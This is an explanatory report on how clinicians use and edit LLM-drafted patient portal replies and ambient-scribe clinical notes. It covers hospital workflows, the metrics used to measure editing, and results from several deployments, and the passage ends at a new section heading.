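# How clinicians edit AI-drafted patient messages and clinical notes

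## How does an AI draft become a sent reply or a signed note?

Clinicians in many hospitals now start replies and notes from a draft written by a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation. When a patient sends a message through the health system's website or app (a portal message), the model drafts the reply. When a patient comes in for a consultation, software called an ambient scribe records the conversation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician, who may be a doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist, can accept, edit or discard the draft. A draft is supposed to reach the patient, or enter the medical record as a signed note, only after the clinician has accepted or edited it.

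Both tools work through the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's patient charts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that live trials of drafted replies took place mainly in the record system of one American company, Epic Systems, often with OpenAI's GPT-4. Much of the evidence on replies therefore concerns a single vendor's design and a model that is now several generations old.

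### Why health systems adopted the tools, and how far they have spread

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems offer a patient portal, and that message volume rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a later analysis in which patient-written messages grew 153% between 2020 and 2025, and the average sender went from 2.2 to 5.4 messages a year. Guo and colleagues conclude instead that messages per person have levelled off while the total keeps rising. The two findings may differ because they cover different groups of people.

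*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians spent up to 50 minutes a day on up to 20 patient messages, with 37% of that work done outside working hours. Researchers have linked this workload to burnout, and hospitals hoped that AI drafts would reduce it.

Two early studies suggest that AI drafts may make inbox work feel less burdensome, but neither found that they save time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Task load scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion scores also fell, but time per reply did not change significantly. Only 73 of the clinicians completed both surveys and the pilot had no control group, so enthusiasm for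 a new tool may explain part of the drop. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design at the University of California San Diego, randomly staggering when 52 physicians got access to drafts. Access was associated with 22% more time spent reading, 18% longer replies and no significant change in time spent writing.

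With notes, the burden is typing during and after the visit. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology, attributes the demand for AI documentation partly to electronic billing and to the detail that insurers require before they pay. Some clinics had hired human scribes, but they need continual training and often leave. AI scribes do save some time. HIT Consultant reports a study of 1,800 clinicians at five academic centres in which those using AI scribes spent about 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of patient care and saw roughly one more patient every two weeks.

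Health systems have bought these tools faster than individual clinicians have started using them. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a market research firm's survey of executives at 120 US health systems, in which 68% had AI note-taking and 36% had AI-drafted replies to patients. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 19% of physicians reported using AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024, and 28% reported using it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21%. That last category covers more than ambient scribes, so it gives only a rough idea of how many physicians use one.

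Austin Regional Clinic in Texas shows the same gap. It offers an AI scribe to all of its roughly 450 clinicians but doesn't require them to use it, and about 126 were doing so, according to TechTarget's *Why one clinic lets physicians choose when & how*. Researchers at Emory University found that 62% of US hospitals on Epic's system had adopted an ambient tool by 2025, with adoption more common among large, metropolitan and financially stronger hospitals. But a hospital counts as an adopter however few of its doctors use the tool. Epic says 85% of its customers are live with its generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, but that figure covers all of the company's AI assistants and doesn't measure the number of drafts.

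PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that Abridge, a scribe vendor, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, and that the Cleveland Clinic used a rival product in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in the first year of use. At that scale, even a rare error that slips through review would appear in many charts.

### From a patient's message to a sent reply

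Hospitals that draft replies through Epic follow much the same steps. A smaller model (GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stanford and in Groningen) first sorts each patient message into one of four categories preset by Epic: general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, or written instruction, for a larger model, GPT-4. The record system adds the message and some data from the patient's chart to the prompt, and GPT-4 writes the draft.

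The hospital has some control over the prompt. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at UW Health in Wisconsin of prompts that told the model to answer as a helpful and honest primary care provider, open with a formal greeting and avoid mentioning other doctors. In Groningen, a team revised each prompt three to six times, testing every version on at least 20 old messages. The prompts were then fixed, and clinicians there had no access to them. A dermatologist and a nephrologist used the same four prompts.

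The prompt contains only part of the patient's chart, and how much it contains varies, which affects what the draft can get right. Stanford and UW Health included the most recent clinic note alongside fields such as age and allergies. The fields that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues list for Groningen include medications and future appointments but no clinic note. Such a prompt can name a drug without giving the doctor's reason for choosing it or what the doctor meant to try next. Hu and colleagues describe one live pilot in which adding the clinician's latest assessment and plan made some of the replies useful.

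Some messages never get a draft. Stanford excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages that Stanford's clinicians answered during the pilot, 75% had a draft available, 20% were excluded, and 5% had no draft because of technical limits.

In San Diego, the draft usually appeared within a minute of the message, and if none appeared within four minutes, the physician saw only the message. When there is a draft, the clinician sees it with the message and can start from it or from a blank reply. The average Stanford clinician started from the draft for about 20% of the replies where one was available, though other hospitals report quite different rates. Groningen's system does not let clinicians send a draft without reviewing it first.

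The reply goes out in the clinician's name. UW Health tells patients in general terms that AI may help to draft replies but does not label individual messages. San Diego adds a line by default, stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named doctor reviewed and edited it. One of the two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full already ends with this line, before any doctor has reviewed or edited the text. The line therefore reflects the hospital's policy and is not evidence that a doctor followed it.

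The same draft shows why problems can be hard for a reviewer to spot, because nothing in it was rude, garbled or obviously false. A patient had written about a knee that had improved and an elbow that hurt. GPT-4's draft was friendly and suggested that an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening but changed the medical advice. Without a fall or an impact, an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and the physician wanted to examine the elbow before exposing the patient to one. Tai-Seale and colleagues judged that the draft had given clinical advice outside its scope.

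Epic's customers have since begun to use the software to draft messages that aren't replies to patients' questions. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced in September that its clinicians can have the software draft a plain-language explanation for the patient while they review laboratory and imaging results.

### From a conversation to a signed note

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes how cardiologists use an ambient scribe at the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam. The cardiologist first asks for the patient's consent to have the computer listen in, then taps a smartphone that serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, and a note appears in the patient's chart 15 to 60 seconds later. The hospital deletes the audio after a week.

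Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how several programs turn a clinical visit into a draft note. The device converts sound into numbers, speech recognition converts the numbers into a transcript, and further processing labels who was speaking. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, following instructions about format. Each stage has only the previous stage's output to work from, so early mistakes tend to carry through to the note. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may report a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

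An AI scribe's draft note leaves out anything nobody says aloud, such as a swollen ankle the doctor sees or the spot a patient points to as painful. The doctor's reasoning often goes unspoken too. In one of the workflows tested for *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, the physician dictated the examination findings into the recording after the appointment to fill this gap. Tone is harder to dictate. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told KFF Health News, in a report carried by HealthDay (2026), that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that his scribe picks this up badly.

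Some scribes, including Epic's, also draw on the chart. Meijer and de Jong give the example of a patient who mentions a "diuretic", which the software can match to a documented prescription for furosemide, 20 mg once daily. A scribe that uses only the conversation can't do this. The chart supplies doses and test results, but not findings from today's examination that nobody said aloud or typed.

The clinician then reads the draft, edits it and signs. Many of the errors in drafted notes and replies are hallucinations or omissions. A hallucination is content that nothing in the conversation or the record supports. An omission is relevant information that the system had but left out of the draft. The swollen ankle is not an omission, because the software never received that information, but the next doctor to read the note still won't find it there. Meijer and de Jong once found the line "Advice: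 continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft, after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. Their scribe also misheard the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care.

### What the clinician answers for

All of this assumes that a clinician reviews every draft and is responsible for the result. Groningen makes review mandatory. Kuhn and Meijer and de Jong both hold the clinician responsible for whatever is in the signed note, regardless of who or what wrote the first version. The same assumption lets hospitals treat the software as clerical. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say their tool falls outside Europe's medical device rules because it offers no clinical decision support. That description does not fit San Diego's elbow draft very well, although the draft came from the same vendor's system.

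Review protects the patient only if the reviewer is looking for errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the smooth prose of AI drafts could encourage it. Kuhn warns that a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny it needs. Habit can also lead to too little checking. Meijer and de Jong say that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found this unsafe with AI drafts because readers easily miss mistakes no human would make. They now advise reading every line before signing.

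Reading every line takes up time that the hospital hoped to save. Boyer fears that managers will schedule more patients in the time they expect AI to save, leaving him with more notes to correct and less time for each. Kaiser Permanente responds that it does not require clinicians to use AI.

Checking a note is a different task from checking a reply. A note records a visit the clinician attended, so she can compare the draft with her memory and, at OLVG, with a recording that is available for a week. A reply gives new advice about what the patient should do next, so she cannot check it against a past event. A transcript could not have shown that the suggested elbow x-ray was a poor idea; the physician had to make that clinical decision herself, with a fluent answer already on the screen. A patient may act on a bad reply the same afternoon, while a bad note can sit in the chart until another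 clinician relies on it.

A clinical note records a visit, but its assessment and plan also look forward. The scribe that Epic released in early 2026 recommends orders as well, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. A doctor who reviews that output is checking both a record of the visit and a proposal for treatment.

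## How is clinicians' editing measured?

Researchers usually measure editing from data saved by the record system, and rarely by watching clinicians review drafts. The data include whether the clinician chose the draft or a blank page, the text of the draft, the text the clinician sent or signed, and the time of each step. From these data, researchers calculate how often clinicians use drafts, how much of the text they change and how long they take. These measures have no standard formulas, so two hospitals can publish very different figures even if their clinicians behave identically.

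### How often clinicians use drafts

A utilisation rate is the number of times clinicians started from a draft, divided by the number of times they could have. The second number is hard to define. Suppose the software writes 1,000 drafts in a week, clinicians reply to 200 of the messages, and 40 of those replies start from the draft. Clinicians have used 4% of the drafts, but 20% of their replies started from one. The 4% is more useful for judging how much unwanted text the software produces, and the 20% for judging how often clinicians use a draft when they reply.

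A health system in New York had results close to these invented numbers. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals there and reports a utilisation rate of 19.4%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so if the 19.4% is a share of replies, clinicians used fewer than 4% of the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reported that about a fifth of providers chose to start from a draft, which treats the rate of use as a share of people. A rate of about a fifth could mean that a fifth of the staff use drafts for every reply or that everybody uses them for a fifth of their replies, and a hospital would have a different problem in each case.

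The averaging method can also change the figure. If one doctor starts from the draft in 10 of 100 replies and another in 9 of 10, pooling their replies gives 17%, while averaging their two rates gives 50%. The 20% from Stanford's pilot is an average across clinicians.

A clinician can also start from a draft and delete nearly all of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some Groningen doctors had opened the draft when they meant to open a blank reply. These cases still count as use in a utilisation rate, so researchers also compare the draft with the final text.

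### How much of the text clinicians change

Suppose the software drafts this 20-word reply: "Thank you for your message. Your blood test was normal. Please keep taking the tablets and book another appointment soon." The doctor changes the last sentence to "Please stop taking the tablets and call us." This edit removes five words and adds three, so the final reply has 18 words, 15 of them from the draft. Depending on the formula, the doctor changed between 10% and 28% of the text.

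| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the draft that survives | shared words ÷ words in draft | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Share of the final text that comes from the draft | shared words ÷ words in final text | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| Edit distance | fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions | 5 |
| Normalised edit distance | edit distance ÷ words in draft | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Vendor's percentage edited | word edits ÷ words in final text | 5/18 = 28% |
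| Groningen's "words adjusted" | difference in length ÷ words in draft | 2/20 = 10% |

The edit distance is five because three new words count as replacements for old ones (keep/stop, book/call, another/us) and the other two old words count as deletions. If the doctor had instead cut the five-word greeting and added three new words at the end, none of the new words would count as replacements. The edit distance would be eight, although the doctor would still have removed five words and added three.

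Edit distance also depends on whether edits are counted in words or characters. Changing "hypotension" to "hypertension" is one edit in words and two in characters. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a study of AI notes in primary care, counted characters, then assumed six characters per word to estimate how many words needed correcting per minute of consultation. It also compared the raw transcript with a corrected transcript, so its figure reflects speech recognition errors and can't be compared with figures for edited notes.

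Vendors of ambient scribes often supply their own measure of editing. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) used one in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot at the University of California, Davis. The vendor counted every word added, deleted or substituted, divided the total by the number of words in the final note, and subtracted the result from one to get the "percentage retained". The researchers converted this back into a percentage changed, which they describe as the share of AI-generated words that doctors changed. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the count includes words the doctor added and the denominator is the length of the doctor's final note rather than the AI draft.

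The choice of denominator matters most when a doctor changes a note's length. A doctor who cuts a 200-word draft to 50 words has deleted 150 words, which is 300% of the final note. One who expands a 100-word draft to 200 words has added 100 words, or only 50% of the final note. The figures from UC Davis stop at 100%, so either no doctor cut a note that heavily or the vendor caps the score. Relying on a vendor for these figures can also leave gaps in the data. Because of technical problems, Taylor and colleagues got note-by-note figures for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

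Counting additions and deletions separately is more informative than any single percentage. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* did this for 248 notes and found that doctors typically added 50 words and deleted none. A combined score would not show whether those 50 words had been added or deleted, although additions suggest that the scribe leaves things out and deletions suggest that it writes too much.

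### Word overlap and its limits

ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which come from research on automatic summaries and machine translation, measure the word overlap between a candidate text and a reference text. The recall form of ROUGE-1 divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the reference. BLEU-1 divides it by the number of words in the candidate, and usually also lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference. If the draft is the candidate and the doctor's reply is the reference, the example above scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on BLEU-1. Swapping the two texts swaps the denominators, so a published score means little unless the researchers state which text was the reference.

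Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used both ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 on live replies in Groningen. They counted a draft as substantially used if its BLEU-1 score was at least 0.1, which they interpret as a match of at least 10% of the words. Their scores don't fit the simple formulas. Among the replies above this cutoff, drafts and final texts had nearly the same median length (53 and 54 words), so the two scores should have been similar, but the median ROUGE-1 was 0.86 and the median BLEU-1 was 0.51. Below the cutoff, the median ROUGE-1 was still 0.58, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than one word in ten matching. The software may explain this, because common BLEU programs score runs of up to four words by default, and even light editing breaks up many such runs. If that happened here, the cutoff was much stricter than 10%, and the researchers treated some drafts as mostly discarded when they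 weren't.

Some overlap also occurs by chance, since any two replies to the same patient will share words such as "you" and "the". In Groningen, replies that doctors started from a blank page had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.16 against the AI draft, so a score of that size is not evidence that anyone used the draft.

The study's "percentage of words adjusted" compares only the lengths of the draft and the edited text, so a doctor who replaced all 20 words of a draft with 20 different ones would be counted as having adjusted 0% of it.

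Word overlap also ignores word order. "Stop the aspirin and continue the metformin" and "Stop the metformin and continue the aspirin" contain the same words, so they get a perfect score. Conversely, the score falls when a doctor rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss synonyms and paraphrases. They decided against more advanced alternatives, partly because those need much more computing power.

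### Dartmouth's attempt to measure meaning

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem of paraphrase by estimating how many sentences a clinician would have to add to a draft or delete from it to get the reply she wanted.

The team collected about 146,000 conversations from a largely rural US health system, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's reply. The 10,105 patients had written to primary care clinics between 2020 and 2024. Nearly all of these conversations, 144,000 of them, served as training data. The researchers scored drafts on 700 messages:

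- 300 real messages, with the replies that clinicians had sent at the time
- 300 real messages, for which four nurses wrote new replies as if they had unlimited time
- 100 partly synthetic messages, which a primary care clinician answered in the same unhurried way

For each message, a language model trained as a judge takes the clinician's reply one sentence at a time and looks for content in the draft with the same meaning. The sentence counts as an expected match if the judge finds such content, and as an expected addition if it doesn't, because the clinician would have had to write it. Any sentences left over in the draft are expected deletions. For example, the judge accepts "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" as a match for "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms". It agreed with human annotators on 96% of its decisions, but the test had only 50 examples, with drafts from a single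 model.

Suppose a draft has eight sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. Recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, is 2/5, or 0.40. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 2/8, or 0.25. The edit-F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.31

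The researchers tested six models. Three of them, Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B, are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The researchers tested the other three, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, only on the partly synthetic messages, because they would not send those models real patient data.

All six models drafted replies from a plain prompt and from one that described eight themes of good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if things get worse. For the small models, the team also tried including five similar past conversations in the prompt, training on the 144,000 conversations, and a method called TADPOLE, which takes a model already trained on the conversations and trains it to prefer replies rich in the eight themes over versions with that content removed.

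These are some of the scores on the 100 partly synthetic messages. The last row uses 40 of those messages, each answered by three clinicians, and treats one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician.

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain prompt (average) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Small models, TADPOLE (average) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
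| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The best TADPOLE model, a version of Qwen, scored 0.25. Scores were lower on the 300 replies that clinicians had sent, where the small models averaged 0.10 with a plain prompt and 0.15 with the best method. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that these replies were harder to predict because busy clinicians paste in standard phrases and know things not in the chart summary given to the model.

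In the last row, a colleague's reply scored no better than the best models' drafts, so a low score in the other rows doesn't necessarily mean that a draft is bad. When a patient wrote about feeling weak, one clinician asked about dizziness and blood pressure, and another asked about fever, weight loss and bowel habits, so either reply would have scored poorly as a draft of the other.

The choice of comparison also affects one of the study's main findings, that models rarely ask patients follow-up questions. Averaged across the three sets, 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, against 2% of the small models' drafts from a plain prompt. But the survey form for the new replies had a separate box for such questions, and 79% of clinicians' replies in the partly synthetic set included one. Only 5% of the replies that clinicians had sent at work did. The models ask too little by the standard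 of an unhurried clinician, but most of the gap disappears when their drafts are compared with the replies patients actually received.

### What the 26% means

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that their best models would cut clinicians' edits by 25–26%, but these percentages are just the models' edit-F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.26. Claude scored 0.25 without any adaptation, and Gemini scored 0.26 with only a longer prompt. None of the methods tailored a model to an individual clinician, although the paper recommends doing so. Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, is therefore wrong to attribute the 26% reduction to adapting the models to individual physicians. The release also credits adaptation with a 33% improvement in accuracy, but this is a relative gain in a low score. For the small models in the table, TADPOLE raised the average from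 0.16 to 0.20.

The 26% is a reduction from the number of edits a clinician would make by deleting the whole draft one sentence at a time and then writing the reply. In the eight-sentence example, with a five-sentence reply, that would take 13 edits. Correcting the draft takes six deletions and three additions, or nine edits, which is 31% fewer and matches the edit-F1 of 0.31. But a real clinician can open a blank reply and write the five sentences, which takes fewer edits than correcting the draft.

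The amount of editing work also depends on how long it takes to delete a sentence and to write one. Gemini's best precision was 0.20, so its drafts contained about four unwanted sentences for every useful one. Such a draft saves time only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence takes less than a quarter of the time needed to write a useful one. That seems possible for a clinician who can see at a glance that a paragraph should go, but less likely for one who has to check each claim against the chart. The study has no data on how long either kind of edit takes.

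### Does editing take longer than writing?

The Dartmouth study compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing them. No clinician rewrote a draft or was timed doing so, and the health system was not using such drafts for live messages. Even so, several news reports said that correcting AI drafts takes doctors longer than writing the text themselves. ICT&Health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026) said this happens in many cases, and JUCM went further with its headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*.

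The claim seems to have started with Dartmouth's own release, which says that physicians "may" spend longer editing than writing and leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. In the release, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, suggests that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message might be better off starting from scratch, and guesses that the real benefits would begin when she edits less than 30%. He also says that physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) was more careful than most coverage and pointed out that the release reported no prospective measurements of clinicians' time.

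Edit-F1 may also overstate how much clinicians would change. It is based on the assumption that a clinician would edit the draft into the reply she would have written without it. She may instead accept a different but adequate answer, or the draft may influence what she decides to say.

Timings from live use are better evidence, and they suggest that editing a draft takes about as long as writing a reply from scratch. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used the record system's audit log, which records the time of each action. Groningen's doctors took a median of 157 seconds to reply from a blank page and 153 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the draft, they spent longer reading before they began and less time writing. When they threw most of the draft away, the median was 171 seconds, which is at least in the direction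 Burdick suggests. However, the doctors chose which drafts to use, so the messages in each group may have differed in difficulty. The San Diego trial, which had a stronger design, also found no time saving.

Audit logs can overstate the time a doctor spends on a message, because a doctor who leaves it open while taking a phone call appears to be working on it. The Groningen team therefore dropped messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, which removes interruptions but may also remove the hardest replies.

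There is less evidence for notes than for messages. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, found that few studies measure the burden of editing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The emergency department study calculated that typing its 248 final notes would have taken 17.4 hours, assuming 52 words a minute. Typing speed is a poor guide to how long doctors take to write or correct a note, because they also need time to think as they write and to find mistakes in a draft.

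### Small edits and unread drafts

Text measures give some indication of whether a draft is useful. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which such scores correlated strongly with clinicians' decisions to use a draft. But the measures count every changed word equally. In the invented reply about the blood test, changing "keep" to "stop" reverses the treatment and counts as one edit, while changing the request to book an appointment counts as four. San Diego's draft about the painful elbow contained two routine sentences on where to find test results. Deleting them would count as 26 edits, while deleting "an x-ray or" would count as three, even though the x-ray was the suggestion the physician objected to. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes the same criticism of research on notes, where overall similarity scores don't show which content the clinician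 changed.

A draft with no edits is the hardest to interpret, because the clinician may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have signed without reading. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time, since a sudden change in either could mean that doctors have become less vigilant. A rise in unedited notes would still be ambiguous, because better software would also cause one.

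Time stamps only partly show whether a clinician read a draft. A 400-word note signed two seconds after it appeared was probably not read, but a note that stayed open for three minutes may not have been read either. According to TechTarget, the New York researchers estimated that reading the draft along with the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. They could not tell from their logs how often clinicians who wrote their own replies had read the draft first.

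## How often do clinicians use drafted replies, and how much do they change?

Published rates of use range from 12% to 58%, with several close to 20%. Clinicians usually rewrote a good part of the drafts they used, and the drafts saved little or no time per reply. These are early results. Epic announced its pilot of drafted replies in April 2023 and has since extended it to many health systems (*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*), but the studies in the table below had all stopped observing clinicians by August 2024. GPT-4 wrote the drafts in all of them except perhaps the New York study, for which NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* mentions only an embedded generative AI tool.

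In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) followed nine clinics in one of the larger deployments, at the UCHealth system in Colorado. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* describes another, which ran for a year across 13 outpatient specialties. Wang and Wang (2026) give what appear to be timings from that second deployment in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

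| Study, site and dates | Staff | Denominator | Utilisation | Editing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afshar and colleagues, Wisconsin, Apr–Dec 2023 | 27 physicians | 7,605 drafts | 17.5% | 2.6% of all drafts sent with little or no change | – |
| Same site, Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | 27 physicians, 17 nurses | 2,573 drafts | 35.8% | – | – |
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford, Jul–Aug 2023 | 162 clinicians | Replies with a draft available, averaged by clinician | 20% | – | No significant change |
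| Tai-Seale and colleagues, San Diego, summer 2023 | 52 physicians with drafts, 70 without | – | – | Replies 18% longer | Reading 22% longer, no significant change in writing |
| English and colleagues, Colorado, Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | Nurses, medical assistants, physicians and others | 21,323 drafts | 12% | 5 of 43 surveyed clinicians said large edits were rarely needed | – |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout*, Aug 2023–Jul 2024 | 323 clinicians and support staff | Mean for the pilot | 38% | – | 13 seconds less per response |
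| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, New York, Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | 75 health professionals | Replies, almost certainly | 19.4% | – | Median 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, Groningen, Mar–Jun 2024 | 100 clinicians | 919 replies | 58% | ROUGE-1 of 0.86 where doctors kept at least a tenth of the draft | Median 153 seconds where they kept a tenth, 157 from a blank page |

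### Different denominators

Wisconsin and Colorado divided by the number of drafts, while Stanford and Groningen divided by the number of replies.

New York's 19.4% is almost certainly a share of replies, though its denominator is less clear. NYU Tandon gives it as cases "where a draft was shown", which could mean every message, since the software drafted a reply to all of them. But the study covered about 55,000 messages, of which roughly 11,000 got a reply, and 19.4% of 55,000 is about 10,700. Nearly every reply would then have started from a draft, yet the researchers had enough replies written from scratch to compare the two groups.

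Colorado staff used 12% of drafts, but the share of their replies that started from a draft depends on how many messages they answered. That share would be about 60% if they answered only a fifth of their messages, as staff in New York did, and 12% if they answered every message. English and colleagues don't report the number of replies, so the share could be anywhere in that range. Wisconsin staff used 36% of all drafts in the last two months of data, so they must have answered a larger share of their messages than New York staff did.

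Groningen's 58% is the highest rate in the table, but it counts drafts that doctors opened and then mostly deleted. They started 529 of the 919 replies from a draft and passed the study's cutoff of a tenth in only 227, which is 25% of all replies. (That cutoff may have been stricter than the researchers intended, so the true share could be somewhat higher.)

Pooling all the clinicians' replies would lower Stanford's 20% to about 14.5%, because clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each and sent an average of 59.4 replies for which a draft was available. Use was very uneven. Ten gastroenterology nurses used an average of 45 drafts each, together about a third of the pilot's total.

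### Who uses drafts, and for which messages

How often clinicians use drafts varies by job as well as by hospital. In Stanford's primary care clinics, pharmacists started 44% of their replies from the draft, compared with 15% for physicians and advanced practice clinicians (such as nurse practitioners) and 11% for nurses. In gastroenterology, the rate was 29% for nurses and 24% for physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Some of these groups were very small, with only eight pharmacists and four primary care nurses.

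In Colorado, 11 of the 12 nurses who answered a survey said drafts helped them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. At Stanford, however, primary care nurses were the group least likely to recommend the tool. English and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because each group sees different messages. Physicians may get the complicated ones, which are harder for the model, while medical assistants may consider anything clinical outside their job. In the pilot across 13 specialties, clinicians' usage rate was 43%, higher than that of support staff.

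Nurses may therefore not be the reason draft use in Wisconsin rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The hospital added 17 nurses to the pilot and gave staff more training at the same time. Afshar and colleagues don't report separate rates for nurses and physicians in that period, so the physicians may have started using more drafts too.

In Groningen, the share of replies started from a draft varied widely by specialty. Orthopaedic surgeons started all 27 of their replies from a draft and neurologists 95% of theirs, compared with 30% for gastroenterologists and 21% for oncologists. All the specialties had the same four prompts. Specialties that often started from drafts did not necessarily keep much of them. Ear, nose and throat doctors started 93% of their replies from a draft, but only 43% of those passed the cutoff. Nephrologists started less than half of theirs from a draft, and 67% of those passed.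 Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think that generic prompts may suit some specialties better than others, and that doctors who get many questions about procedures may find drafts more useful. This is a guess, because they didn't ask the doctors.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found shortcomings in how primary care drafts delivered information in 33 of 62 replies to clerical messages (53%), compared with 56 of 139 replies to general ones (40%). The model could see the patient's medications but not the clinic notes. A patient asking about a form or a referral often needs to know its status, which a medication list doesn't show.

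Without information about the clinic, a model can also draft a reply that would be better suited to a different one. A patient in Colorado wrote that a thin, yellowish liquid had trickled from one nostril. The draft raised the possibility of a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, and advised an appointment as soon as possible. The model had no information about which kind of clinic had received the message. English and colleagues thought the reply might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in this one.

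The hospitals also recruited staff differently. Groningen included only clinicians who had completed an online course, which probably selected for interest in the tool. Stanford enrolled everyone in the chosen divisions and let them opt out. Groningen's 100 clinicians also sent far fewer replies, about nine each in 16 weeks, compared with 79 each in five weeks at Stanford. Clinicians who answer few messages may be more willing to look at a draft than those with a full inbox.

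Language doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since the highest rate of use comes from the hospital in Groningen, where the drafts were in Dutch. But nobody has compared Dutch and English drafts under the same conditions. Early Dutch drafts contained mistakes such as "no ears" for hearing loss, which the team fixed by revising the prompts before the study began.

### What clinicians change in the drafts they use

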